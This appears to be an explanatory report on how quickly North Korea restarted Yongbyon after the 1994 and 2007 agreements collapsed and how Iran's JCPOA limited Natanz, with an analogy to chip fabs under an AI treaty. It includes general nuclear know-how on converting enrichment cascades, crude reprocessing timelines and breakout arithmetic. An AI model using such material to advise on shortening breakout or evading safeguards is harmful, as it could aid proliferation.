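# Nuclear precedents for restarting declared facilities after an agreement collapses

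## What is breakout from a declared facility?

Nuclear breakout is a state's move from permitted nuclear work to making the material for a bomb. A state can attempt it in a secret plant or by converting a declared facility, which is one it has already reported to international inspectors, to weapons work. A declared facility has an advantage because its buildings are standing, its machines have run before, and the people who ran them are usually still employed there.

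Arms agreements tend to leave that advantage in place. North Korea's 1994 agreement with the United States put a reactor and a plutonium plant at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, under seal. Iran's 2015 agreement with six powers cut the number of machines enriching uranium at Natanz, in the centre of the country, and put the surplus in monitored storage. The North Korean agreement broke down in late 2002, the United States left the Iranian one in May 2018, and North Korea and Iran both resumed work that the agreements had barred. How long that took matters beyond nuclear policy, because an international agreement on artificial intelligence could similarly leave chip factories standing.

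### Two routes to bomb material

About 0.7% of the atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. Almost all the rest are uranium-238, which does not. Enrichment raises the uranium-235 share. Operators of a centrifuge plant spin uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 crowd towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis a little richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge achieves very little, so engineers connect them in cascades, where each stage feeds the next. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for weapons. Power-station fuel typically contains less than 5% uranium-235 and weapons use about 90%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit*, a briefing for the US Congress.

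Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, quotes the nonproliferation specialist Marvin Miller on how a state would switch an enrichment plant to weapon-grade uranium. In a plant with many parallel cascades, the operator feeds the low-enriched product of one cascade into another and repeats this until the uranium reaches the concentration a weapon needs. Centrifuges hold very little gas, so the plant settles into full production within hours of such a change, while the older gaseous-diffusion plants needed months.

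Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium-238 in the fuel captures a neutron and decays in two steps into plutonium-239. It stays in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste, and chemists have to dissolve the fuel behind heavy shielding to separate it, a process called reprocessing. Cochran notes that at Hanford, the American wartime plutonium site, the first fuel cooled for only 32 to 50 days before processing, and plutonium emerged within a week of the start of a batch. He also cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study of a crude reprocessing plant that could be built in four to six months and produce about ten kilograms of plutonium metal after a week of operation. A state that already holds a pond full of spent fuel can skip the slowest step, running the reactor.

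### What the treaty permits

Civilian industry uses enrichment and, in a few countries, reprocessing, and international law does not ban either outright. The main agreement is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. It opened for signature in 1968 and now covers all but a handful of states. Article II commits states without nuclear weapons never to make or acquire them, and Article III commits them to accept inspection. Article IV preserves their "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The treaty never mentions enrichment by name. The Obama administration took this to mean that there is no explicit right to enrich, but the treaty does not prohibit enrichment either. A member may own a plant that can make bomb material, provided that inspectors can account for what passes through it.

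The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna is responsible for the accounting, which specialists call safeguards. The state reports how much nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the state's records, fix seals and cameras to equipment, and swab surfaces for particles of uranium enriched beyond the declared level. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists three aims for a state under comprehensive inspection: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activity anywhere in the country. Inspectors can see from a broken seal that someone has opened a valve, but the seal cannot keep the valve shut. The agency relies on the fear of early discovery to deter violations, and it concedes that absolute assurance is impossible.

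Many specialists worry more about secret plants than declared ones. James Clapper, then US director of national intelligence, said in 2015 that Iran would more likely use clandestine facilities than declared ones to make weapons-grade uranium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) gives his view some support, recounting that the early safeguards system focused on declared sites and repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones. That reasoning applies best while an agreement is in force. Once a state has sent the inspectors home, it has much less reason to hide, and the plant it already owns may well be the fastest one available.

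A state can also leave the NPT lawfully. Article X allows withdrawal if a party "decides that extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give all other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and a statement of those events. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace the clause to the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. The NPT's drafters added the notice to the Security Council and the duty to give reasons. Both additions make it easier for other states to dispute a withdrawal, but the withdrawing state still judges its own interests.

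The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice of withdrawal, and North Korea tried to leave with even less. It announced its withdrawal on 12 March 1993, then suspended the decision one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it declared that it would be out the next day, arguing that it had already served its notice in 1993. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* describes the country's status under the treaty as still ambiguous.

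Iran's 2015 deal was separate from the NPT, so the American exit from it did not change Iran's NPT obligations, but those are now in question too. Euronews reported in November 2026 that members of parliament were discussing withdrawal from the treaty (*Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). Ten days later, the deputy Azizi announced that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaited a decision by the authorities, according to RIA Novosti (*Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат*, 2026).

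### Measuring the time

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which it cannot rule out the making of a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20% or more). The figures allow for manufacturing losses, and a skilled builder could use less. Cochran gives estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, for a 20-kiloton weapon, roughly the yield of the Nagasaki bomb. Builders with low technical capability would need about 6 kg of plutonium or 16 kg of highly enriched uranium, and highly capable ones 3 kg or 5 kg. His group wanted the official figures for these materials cut by a factor of about eight. If the group was right, breakout times estimated from the IAEA's figures are too long.

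Breakout time is the time a state needs to produce enough material for one bomb, starting from its existing stocks and machines. It does not include making the weapon. Restart time is the time from a decision to resume until the first prohibited output, however small. It may be long for a sealed reactor, but it is almost zero for a centrifuge plant that has kept making reactor fuel under a cap. That plant's breakout time depends on how many machines it runs and how much enriched uranium is already in store.

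Inspection is useful only if detection leaves other governments time to do something, an idea that specialists call timely warning. The arithmetic is simple. Let R be the restart time, P the time from first output to one significant quantity, and D the delay before inspectors notice. The time left for a response is

W = R + P − D

Breakout estimates usually combine R and P. Before the interim deal that froze much of its programme in January 2014, Iran had an estimated breakout time of two to three months. A detection delay (D) of one month would have left one to two months to respond. The 2015 deal lengthened breakout to about a year, so the same delay would have left about eleven months. The deal also gave inspectors daily access to Natanz, which cut D to almost nothing. After that, only a longer R or P could increase the time to respond.

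Cochran thought the official system failed this test. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement aims at "timely detection", and the agency's 2005 planning goals allowed one month to detect diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for material still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The agency estimated that a prepared state needs only seven to ten days to turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into finished bomb components. Cochran found that estimate reasonable, since by his reckoning Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A state could therefore finish its components within the month allowed for detection. He argued that even prompt detection would leave too little time for diplomatic pressure, or for the agency's staff to report to its board and the board to the Security Council.

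Those conversion estimates pessimistically assume, though, that the state has its conversion plants ready, has rehearsed with dummy parts, and has already built and tested everything in the weapon except the nuclear core. In *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Arms Control Association, 2020), Kelsey Davenport objected to treating the time needed to produce the material as the time needed to build a bomb. Former US officials had estimated that the weapon work would take about a year, and a leaked Israeli assessment of June 2020 estimated that Iran would need six months to produce the material but about two years to build a bomb. Davenport also conceded that weapon work is easier to hide and harder to measure. That is a good reason to keep monitoring the material, since a large, known plant may be the last place where outsiders can see how far a state has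 got.

### From the end of an agreement to a bomb's worth

The time between the collapse of an agreement and a worrying stockpile has three stages. The first, from the end of the agreement to the decision to resume, depends on politics. Iran waited about a year after the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal before it began to breach the limits. The second, from the decision to the first output, is the restart time proper and depends mostly on the condition of the equipment and the skill of the staff. The third, from first output to a useful quantity, depends on capacity and on whatever material the state has kept.

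Negotiators can influence how long a restart would take by choosing how thoroughly to shut a plant. A freeze shuts and seals the facility but leaves it intact, so a restart means breaking seals, repairing what has decayed and loading fuel. In disablement, crews also remove or cut equipment, so a restart takes longer but remains possible. The IAEA already keeps a list of the equipment essential to each site's operation, and disablement targets items of that kind. After dismantlement, the state would have to rebuild the plant. None of these measures affects material the plant has already produced, so an agreement has to deal with that separately, by shipping it out or diluting it.

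In the Agreed Framework, signed with the United States in Geneva on 21 October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its graphite-moderated reactors and related facilities and eventually dismantle them. The IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994) gave it one month to begin the freeze and allowed IAEA inspectors to monitor the freeze throughout. The freeze covered the 5-megawatt reactor and the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, and it stopped construction of a 50-megawatt reactor there and a 200-megawatt one at Taechon. It did not cover uranium enrichment. In return, an American-led consortium would supply two light-water reactors, a type less suited to weapons work, with a target date of 2003. It would also supply 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year until the first reactor ran. North Korea would finish dismantling its old plants only when the new reactors were complete, and the spent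 fuel would stay in the country until late in that process. NTI's *US-DPRK Agreed Framework* puts the spent fuel at 8,000 rods, which technicians packed into steel cans between 1996 and 2000. The CIA judged it sufficient for several weapons.

The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), or JCPOA, limited Iran's nuclear programme but let it keep running. Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to operate no more than 5,060 first-generation centrifuges at Natanz for ten years. It had installed about 15,400 there by late 2013. For fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level, and do no enrichment at Fordow, its other enrichment site. Surplus centrifuges went into storage under continuous IAEA monitoring, which is closer to disablement than to dismantlement. Iran also gave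 up reprocessing for fifteen years and agreed to rebuild its unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak so that it could not produce weapons-grade plutonium. It made the reactor's original core inoperable, which was the least reversible step in the deal. Monitoring also covered centrifuge parts for twenty years and uranium concentrate for twenty-five.

### Chip factories as declared facilities

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, thin discs that each carry dozens or hundreds of them. Machines lay films on the wafer, print a pattern with light, etch it and alter the silicon's electrical properties, then repeat the cycle over hundreds of steps. A process node is a generation of this technology, such as "7 nm" or "5 nm". The number no longer matches the size of a feature on the chip, as it once did, but a smaller number still means more transistors in the same area and less energy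 per calculation. An AI accelerator, such as one of Nvidia's data-centre processors, is a chip designed for training and running AI models. That work consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of these multiplications at once. A fab changes which chip it prints by changing its masks, the patterned plates that carry the design, so an advanced line that makes phone processors can also make accelerators.

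An agreement to limit AI would need something to count. Nuclear inspectors count uranium and plutonium, Baker observes, because getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step towards a bomb, and because both metals are rare and emit radiation. Software can't be counted this way, since anyone can copy it. Advanced chips are a closer equivalent. Training the largest models takes many thousands of them, which is why Baker and others would check compliance with AI rules through the hardware. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and every accelerator is made in a fab before it goes to a data centre that might be in any country. So a state might declare its fabs, admit inspectors to check what the lines produce, and promise to make phone and car chips but no accelerators, or only an agreed number. A fab under those terms would resemble Natanz under the JCPOA, a working plant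 with a full staff, making a permitted product on equipment that could also make the forbidden one.

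## How fast did North Korea restart Yongbyon in 2003?

North Korea told the IAEA on 12 December 2002 that it was ending the freeze at Yongbyon, and about eleven weeks later its 5-megawatt reactor was running again. Its officials said they had started separating plutonium from the 8,000 stored fuel rods about five weeks after that notice and had finished by the end of June 2003. Outsiders could see that the reactor had started but could not see the plutonium, and in 2003 few of them believed the plutonium claim.

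### From the oil cut-off to the treaty exit

A dispute over uranium enrichment, which the freeze did not cover, ended the freeze. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret enrichment programme, but North Korea denied making the admission. On 14 November the American-led consortium that supplied heavy oil under the Agreed Framework suspended deliveries, starting with the December shipment, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

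The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), a report to the agency's board dated 30 December, covers the following weeks almost day by day. In its letter of 12 December, North Korea asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras from all the frozen facilities and warned that it would remove them itself if the agency did not. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, proposed a meeting of technical experts. North Korea replied on 14 December that the freeze was a matter between itself and the United States.

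A week later, on 21 December, the inspectors reported that North Korean staff had cut most of the seals at the reactor. The staff cut every seal at the spent fuel pond on 22 December, started on the seals at the fuel fabrication plant on 23 December, and had removed those at the reprocessing plant by 24 December. They told the inspectors that the reactor would restart within one to two months. By 26 December they had moved about 1,000 fresh fuel rods to it, according to PBS NewsHour (2002). North Korea ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, and the last two left on 31 December.

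North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003, when the restart was well under way. The seals had been off for more than two weeks, and *Getting Back to Go* (Wolfsthal, 2003) cites press accounts that about 2,000 fresh rods, a quarter of a full load, were already in the reactor. *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* (Kerr) reports that the announcement included an assurance that North Korea had no intention of making nuclear weapons "at this stage". The treaty's three-month notice period would have made little difference even if North Korea had respected it, because by its end on 10 April the reactor had been operating for about six weeks.

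### January or February?

Sources disagree about when the reactor restarted. *North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework* (Braun, Hecker and colleagues, 2016) and *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (Squassoni, 2004), a briefing for the US Congress, both give January 2003. When Siegfried Hecker, a plutonium specialist and former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, visited Yongbyon a year later, its managers told him the reactor had restarted in February, according to his testimony in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *An Update on North Korean Nuclear Developments* (2004).

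Observations at the time support the managers' account and suggest a restart at the end of February. On 5 February a North Korean spokesman talked of putting the nuclear facilities on a normal footing "after their restart", according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 05 February 2003* (2003). But on 26 February Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, was still praising North Korea for keeping the reactor idle. His spokesman confirmed the restart a day later and said that the reactor had been idle shortly before, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Restarts Reactor At Nuclear Plant* (2003). CNN (2003) reported that American sensors had detected the reactor's heat and that operators had turned it on within the previous couple of days. The Institute for Science and International Security's *March 2003 Satellite Photos of Yongbyon Facilities* (2003) compared February and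 March pictures of the cooling tower and found that a steam plume had appeared.

The January date probably refers to fuel loading, which Braun and colleagues say took place that month. Operators may also have run the reactor at very low power in early February without anyone noticing, but a reactor makes plutonium in proportion to its power, and one too cool to raise steam makes almost none. The restart is therefore best dated to about 25 February, some 75 days after the announcement. The reactor had been idle for eight years, yet the staff overran their own forecast of one to two months by only a few days.

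### Emptying the pond

The 8,000 rods had come out of the same reactor in 1994. They were stored in 400 steel canisters, about 20 rods in each, because their magnesium-alloy cladding corrodes in water. North Korean officials later cited the corrosion to justify reprocessing. Vice Foreign Minister Kim Gye Gwan told Hecker's delegation that reprocessing was the only way to keep the rods safe, and that his government had decided to use the plutonium for weapons only after American hostility grew.

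Before chemical processing could begin, workers had to open the canisters underwater, and each lid had about twenty bolts. Wolfsthal estimated in January 2003 that they could empty eight to ten canisters a day with all four work stations running, and so finish in 40 to 50 days. But two stations were in poor shape and the North Koreans had never used another one efficiently, so the job could take up to four times as long. His overall range was one to six months, and he warned that any estimate was loose. *Satellites Said to See Activity at North Korean Nuclear Site* (Sanger and Schmitt, 2003) reported that American intelligence analysts saw trucks at the pond building in satellite images throughout January but could not tell exactly what the trucks carried.

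The managers told Hecker that they had moved the rods by truck every day in shielded casks and processed them in one continuous campaign from mid-January to the end of June. They said the plant ran around the clock in four six-hour shifts and had a capacity of 375 kg of uranium a day. The dates are consistent with that capacity. The rods contained about 50 tonnes of uranium, which would take 133 days to process at that rate, and the stated campaign lasted about 166 days, so the plant could have been idle one day in five and still finished on time.

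A fast restart was a lot to expect of a reprocessing plant that had run only once before, in a 1990 trial that yielded 62 grams of plutonium and lost almost 30% in the waste. The IAEA had called the plant "extremely primitive" in 1992. North Korea's own statements left the timing unclear. According to Squassoni, its officials announced on 17 April 2003 that they were successfully reprocessing, then within a week softened this to "successfully going forward to reprocess work". On 13 July they told American officials that they had finished on 30 June.

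Outside evidence of activity at the reprocessing plant was mixed. US officials saw signs of it at the end of February, according to CNN's *North Koreans Restart Reactor* (2003), but the March pictures from the Institute for Science and International Security showed nothing obvious. American attempts to detect krypton-85, a radioactive gas that spent fuel releases during reprocessing, suggested some reprocessing but were largely inconclusive. Reprocessing is much harder to observe from above than a running reactor, which emits heat and steam, because the work takes place behind thick concrete in a six-storey building.

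### Hecker's visit

On 8 January 2004 North Korea let five Americans into Yongbyon, the first outsiders there since the inspectors left. John Lewis, a Stanford scholar of Asia, arranged the trip, and Siegfried Hecker was the only member of the group who understood the technology in detail. Two weeks later Hecker told the Senate what he had seen, separating what his hosts told him from what he could check.

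He could confirm that the reactor was operating. The control-room instruments showed it at full thermal power, and steam was rising from the cooling tower in both the morning and the afternoon. He could not judge how well it had run during the previous year.

Hecker was nearly as sure that the fuel rods were gone from the pond. The building had no heating, a thin sheet of ice covered the water, and many of the canisters were missing or open. When he objected that some were still closed, his hosts let him choose one at random and opened it underwater, and it was empty. One canister out of 400 is a small sample, but he also took into account everything else he saw in the pool. He accepted that his hosts might have hidden the rods somewhere else, but thought this made little sense, because the fuel was corroding and moving it into other storage would have been a serious health hazard.

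At the reprocessing plant he looked through shielded windows from a corridor, and the staff answered all his technical questions competently. The equipment was in good repair, and its capacity matched the reprocessing campaign they described. He told them he still could not say whether it had run in the first half of 2003.

Hecker's hosts then offered to show him the product, and brought two sealed glass jars into a conference room. One held 150 grams of green powder, which they described as plutonium oxalate, an intermediate compound. The other held what they said was 200 grams of plutonium metal, a thin-walled funnel left over from a casting. Hecker had brought no instruments, so he put on gloves and held the jar of metal. It was heavy and, in an unheated building, slightly warm. Both fit plutonium, which is much denser than lead and heats itself by radioactive decay. A radiation detector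 went off when a technician switched it on nearby.

These observations were consistent with plutonium but did not prove it. Even if the metal was plutonium, Hecker said, he could not tell whether it came from the 8,000 rods or from work before 1992. The site's director agreed and said that measuring the ratio of plutonium-241 to americium would settle the question. Plutonium-241 decays into americium at a known rate, so the ratio shows how long ago chemists purified the metal, but nobody had the equipment to measure it that day. Hecker saw no evidence about whether North Korea could build a bomb. In a talk the following month, published as *Visit to Yongbyon Nuclear Facilities in North Korea* (Hecker 2004), he judged that the country had "most likely" extracted the plutonium.

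### What later evidence adds

North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. Braun and colleagues believe that the device worked badly and that North Korea's tests relied wholly or mainly on plutonium, so the explosion settled the doubt from 2004 about whether Yongbyon's chemists could make the metal and whether anyone could turn it into a device. The test is much weaker evidence about the 2003 campaign, because the plutonium for a single test could have come from either of two other sources. The operators reprocessed the restarted reactor's fuel between June and December 2005, which probably gave them another 10 to 14 kg, and North Korea may also have held up to about 8.5 kg from before 1992.

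North Korea's June 2008 declaration is more informative. It gave the country's plutonium inventory as 30 kg. The 2005 campaign and the highest of those estimates for the years before 1992 add up to less than 23 kg, so the 30 kg is hard to explain unless some of the 8,000 rods were reprocessed. It is still North Korea's own figure, and Braun and colleagues consider another number in the declaration, the 2 kg supposedly used in a test, not credible. But Hecker also saw the plutonium laboratory in August 2007, fully equipped with sealed glove boxes for handling the metal. After seven years of visits, he and his co-authors treat the reprocessing of the rods as fact.

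The exact dates come only from North Korea's own statements. The independent evidence shows only that the pond was empty by 8 January 2004, almost thirteen months after the freeze ended, which is also consistent with a reprocessing campaign that started late or ran slowly.

### A stock and a flow

The rods mattered so much because they already contained plutonium, 25 to 30 kg by the usual estimate. That is four to five years of output from the reactor, which makes about 6 kg a year when it runs well. If reprocessing went as North Korea described, the plant recovered about 5 kg a month, nearly as much as the reactor makes in a year.

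At a steady 5 kg a month from mid-January, North Korea would have had 8 kg of plutonium, the IAEA's significant quantity, around the beginning of March 2003, about the same week the reactor restarted. Including the five weeks before the campaign began, restart and production together would have taken less than three months. Making plutonium metal may have taken longer, since the staff said they needed three months to install and prepare extra glove boxes for it.

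If the rods had left the country before 2002, North Korea would have needed until about April 2005 to separate 8 kg of plutonium, more than two years after the freeze ended. The reactor restarted in late February 2003 and would have taken sixteen months, until June 2004, to make that much. The fuel would then have had to cool for about five months, on the estimate that Squassoni cites. Because the plutonium would have been spread through all 50 tonnes of the reactor's fuel, the plant would have had to process the entire load, which takes over four months at its stated rate. Operators in a hurry could have shortened the cooling, as the Americans did at wartime Hanford, but this would have saved only three months or so. In fact, the operators took longer. They ran the new fuel for two years, removed it at the end of March 2005 and began to reprocess it that June.

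Leaving the rods in place therefore reduced the warning time by roughly two years. The Agreed Framework's negotiators accepted this because North Korea was unwilling to part with the fuel early and only a few plants abroad could have taken it. For any future deal, Braun and colleagues suggest letting Yongbyon reprocess whatever spent fuel it has and then shipping out the plutonium, because a few kilograms of metal are much easier to guard and move than 50 tonnes of intensely radioactive fuel. This is technically sensible, but it would briefly leave plutonium in North Korea in the form a bomb-maker wants, and the deal would have to last until the shipment left.

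### What eight years of freeze destroyed

The freeze was more effective than Yongbyon's quick restart makes it look. Neither of the two larger reactors that North Korea was building in 1994 ever ran.

| Source of plutonium | Amount | Condition after the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 stored rods | 25–30 kg, once | Usable, though about half the canisters had leaked |
| 5-megawatt reactor, Yongbyon | about 6 kg a year | Maintained, running within eleven weeks |
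| 50-megawatt reactor, Yongbyon | about 56 kg a year if finished | Cracked and corroded, later torn down |
| 200-megawatt reactor, Taechon | about 220 kg a year if finished | No work after 1994, never completed |

The two unfinished reactors accounted for about 276 of the 282 kg of plutonium a year that the three could have produced together, or 98%. North Korea might have struggled to reach this theoretical capacity. The managers told Hecker that the 50-megawatt reactor had been within a year of completion when work stopped, while Wolfsthal thought that both large reactors had been several years away. Either way, North Korea had only one small completed reactor when the freeze ended. Staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee concluded in *North Korea* (2004) that, unless the country had a secret reactor, it could not raise output above 6 kg a year without a major construction project.

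When Hecker drove past the 50-megawatt reactor in 2004, he saw cracked concrete, a badly corroded steel exhaust tower and no construction cranes. The site's director, Ri Hong Sop, was openly dismayed. He was more hopeful in 2005, when he told the Stanford visitors that, according to a design study, work could continue on the original site with much of the original equipment. A year later his staff were still removing rust, and he said the main difficulty was reviving the factories elsewhere that had to supply the parts. By August 2007 the visitors had concluded that neither large reactor was likely to be salvageable, and in November 2010 they saw workers tearing down the one at Yongbyon.

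Upkeep explains much of the contrast. Ri said that his people kept maintaining the small reactor throughout the freeze, but that nobody did any preservation work on the 50-megawatt one. The small reactor survived the freeze because it was finished and had a staff to look after it. The larger one was half-built, and it fell apart because it was exposed to the weather and depended on suppliers who had moved on or closed.

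The fuel fabrication plant also had to treat uranium oxide with hydrofluoric acid, which is extremely corrosive, before it could make uranium metal for the rods. The buildings for that step decayed so badly between 1994 and 2002 that North Korea had to rebuild the line in a different building. Braun and colleagues say this delayed new fuel until 2007.

None of that slowed the restart, because the operators also had fresh rods made before 1994, enough for the load that went in at the start of 2003 and the next one in June 2005. The rods had kept well, and the reactor had only one cladding rupture in its first year back, but the operators removed the first load after two years instead of the usual three because they worried about the old cladding. The Agreed Framework had left this fresh fuel in North Korea too. Without it, the reactor could not have started until the fuel plant was working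 again, which would probably have taken years even if the engineers had rushed the repairs.

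## How much time did disabling Yongbyon buy?

Disablement probably delayed a restart of Yongbyon's reactor by six months to a year, and of its reprocessing plant by no more than a few weeks. The reactor stayed off for much longer, from July 2007 to August 2013. But the disablement agreement collapsed in April 2009, and North Korea seems to have given priority to building a uranium enrichment plant for most of the next four years. It put the centrifuges in a building that the disablement crews had emptied.

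### The agreement of October 2007

The Six-Party Talks between North Korea, the United States, South Korea, China, Japan and Russia began in August 2003. In a joint statement in September 2005, North Korea agreed to abandon its nuclear weapons and programmes, but the talks then stalled, and it carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006. In February 2007 the six governments agreed on first steps to implement the statement. On 15 July North Korea shut Yongbyon down and let IAEA inspectors return to seal it, which more or less restored the 1994 freeze.

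In a joint statement of 3 October 2007, the six governments agreed that North Korea would disable the three plants it used to make plutonium (the fuel fabrication plant, the 5-megawatt reactor and the reprocessing plant) and declare all its nuclear programmes by the end of the year. The other five would supply energy aid equivalent to a million tons of heavy fuel oil. The United States would take North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism and lift trade restrictions under the Trading with the Enemy Act. American technicians supervised the disabling work, which began in November. According to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons: Technical Issues* (2013), US officials wanted to disable the site thoroughly enough that a restart would take twelve months.

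Hecker inspected the disabling work at Yongbyon on 14 February 2008, and his trip report appears in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program* (2008). The site's managers gave him a list of twelve disabling actions, while the Americans worked from a list of eleven.

| Plant | Action | On North Korea's list | On the US list | Done by February 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
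| Fuel fabrication | Remove three tanks for dissolving uranium ore concentrate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fuel fabrication | Remove seven brick-lined uranium conversion furnaces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fuel fabrication | Remove two casting furnaces and eight lathes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fuel fabrication | Bag nearly five tons of uranium oxide powder | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fuel fabrication | Spoil or sell the unused fuel rods | No | Yes | No |
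| Reactor | Cut pipes in the secondary cooling loop | Yes | Yes, as one action with the tower | Yes |
| Reactor | Strip the wooden interior of the cooling tower | Yes | Yes, as one action with the pipes | Yes |
| Reactor | Discharge 8,000 spent fuel rods | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reactor | Remove the control rod drives | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reprocessing | Remove the drive of the trolley that brings in spent fuel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
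| Reprocessing | Cut two of the four steam lines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reprocessing | Remove the crane and door motors at the fuel entrance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reprocessing | Remove the drives of the machines that cut open the fuel cladding | Yes | Yes | Yes |

North Korea counted ten of twelve disabling actions as complete, while the United States counted eight of eleven. The difference matters because North Korea had not agreed to give up its unused fuel rods. The operators could not remove the control rod drives until they had emptied the reactor, and they were unloading it slowly to protest late oil deliveries.

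Crews destroyed very little and, apart from the tower's timber, stored everything they removed at the site. Photographs in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *2008* show lathes wrapped in clear plastic, motors on wooden pallets, and furnace bricks stacked beside bags of mortar sand. To restart the plant, an operator would have to reinstall and test the equipment, but would not have to buy or make most of it.

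At the reprocessing plant, the crews disabled only the front end, where spent fuel comes in. They left alone the hot cells, the shielded rooms where chemists separate plutonium by remote control, because these still held 80 cubic metres of highly radioactive waste from earlier reprocessing. The staff would need a working plant to treat that waste. Hecker thought they could reverse the four disabling actions there within months.

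The seals also did some slow damage by preventing maintenance. Under the 1994 freeze, staff had maintained the small reactor, which is a large part of why it restarted so easily in 2003. In 2008 they told Hecker that they could not maintain anything and would lose the ability to restart if this went on for long, but they did not say how long.

### Why the fuel mattered most

Hecker estimated that, as of the end of February 2008, North Korea could restart all the facilities in 6 to 12 months. He thought a restart would take 12 to 18 months if the operators finished unloading the reactor and the unused fuel was spoiled or bought.

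Crews can repair the three plants at once, so the slowest repair determines the total delay. Repairs at the reprocessing plant would not delay the reactor's restart, but rebuilding the cooling tower might. The chief engineer said that rebuilding the tower's interior would take a year, though Hecker suspected that the engineer's staff could do it much faster if they had to, or find another way to remove the heat.

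The remaining obstacle was fuel. While three-quarters of the load was still in the reactor, the operators could have topped it up from their stock of fewer than 2,000 finished rods. Once they had emptied it, they would need 8,000. They also had about 12,000 bare uranium rods made for the 50-megawatt reactor, which never ran. Hecker thought these would fit the small reactor after some machining, but they needed a magnesium-alloy casing, and the staff would have to reassemble part of the fuel plant to make it. He expected this to take close to a year.

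American officials therefore wanted to keep North Korea from using the bare rods. Bending them would have forced the North Koreans to recast and remachine the metal, which Hecker thought would add several months. Selling them abroad would have added about a year, because the North Koreans would have had to restart the whole fuel plant and make new uranium metal. The plant's fluorination building was in ruins, and the makeshift line that replaced it had not gone into full operation by the time of the shutdown. Few other steps on either list would have delayed a restart as much, and bending the rods was one of the simplest.

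North Korea never sold its 12,000 fuel rods. South Korean technicians visited in January 2009 to discuss a purchase. In late 2010 North Korean officials told American visitors that they would consider selling the rods if the United States reaffirmed a statement from 2000 that it had no hostile intent. According to the Congressional Research Service, American and South Korean officials wanted more than that before returning to talks, because they feared a long negotiation in which North Korea gave up nothing important. They had reason to be wary, but they passed up perhaps a year of extra delay.

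Emptying the reactor made it harder to restart, but it also moved fuel containing plutonium from a shut reactor to a cooling pond, one step closer to the reprocessing plant. Hecker saw this problem in 2008 and urged a last reprocessing campaign under IAEA supervision, followed by shipment of the plutonium, in this case 10 to 12 kg. He and Braun later proposed the same approach for any future deal. The diplomats planned instead to put the fuel into new cans and send it abroad, which Hecker called a monumental job.

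Crews could have done much more damage. *A How-To Guide for Disabling and Dismantling Yongbyon* (2019), published by the North Korea analysis website 38 North, describes filling glove boxes with concrete, removing the remote manipulator arms from the hot cells, and flooding the reactor's cooling circuits and vessel with concrete. By its estimate, 50 to 75 American specialists could make the main plutonium and enrichment plants useless in under a year for $4 million to $6 million. However, rubble full of concrete is harder to clean up later and leaves more radioactive waste. Two other obstacles in 2008 were the liquid waste in the hot cells and a government that clearly wanted to be able to restart the site.

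### Reprocessing in 2009

On 5 April 2009 North Korea launched a long-range rocket, and the UN censured the launch. North Korea announced on 14 April that it was leaving the disarmament agreement, and it expelled the IAEA's inspectors. By then about 6,400 of the 8,000 rods were in the pond. Analysts quoted in AFP's *NKorea needs time to make good on nuke threat* (2009) expected North Korea to need three to six months to extract a bomb's worth of plutonium from the stored rods and six months to a year to restore the whole complex.

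North Korea said on 25 April, eleven days after it quit, that reprocessing had begun. Outside experts had estimated that checking the pipes for leaks and bringing in chemicals would take six to eight weeks. Nobody could verify the claim, but the staff may have had a head start, because they had taken some equipment out of storage during a dispute the previous September. On 13 June North Korea said it had reprocessed more than a third of the rods, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compared that claim with the plant's known capacity. In November North Korea announced that it had finished reprocessing all 8,000 rods by the end of August.

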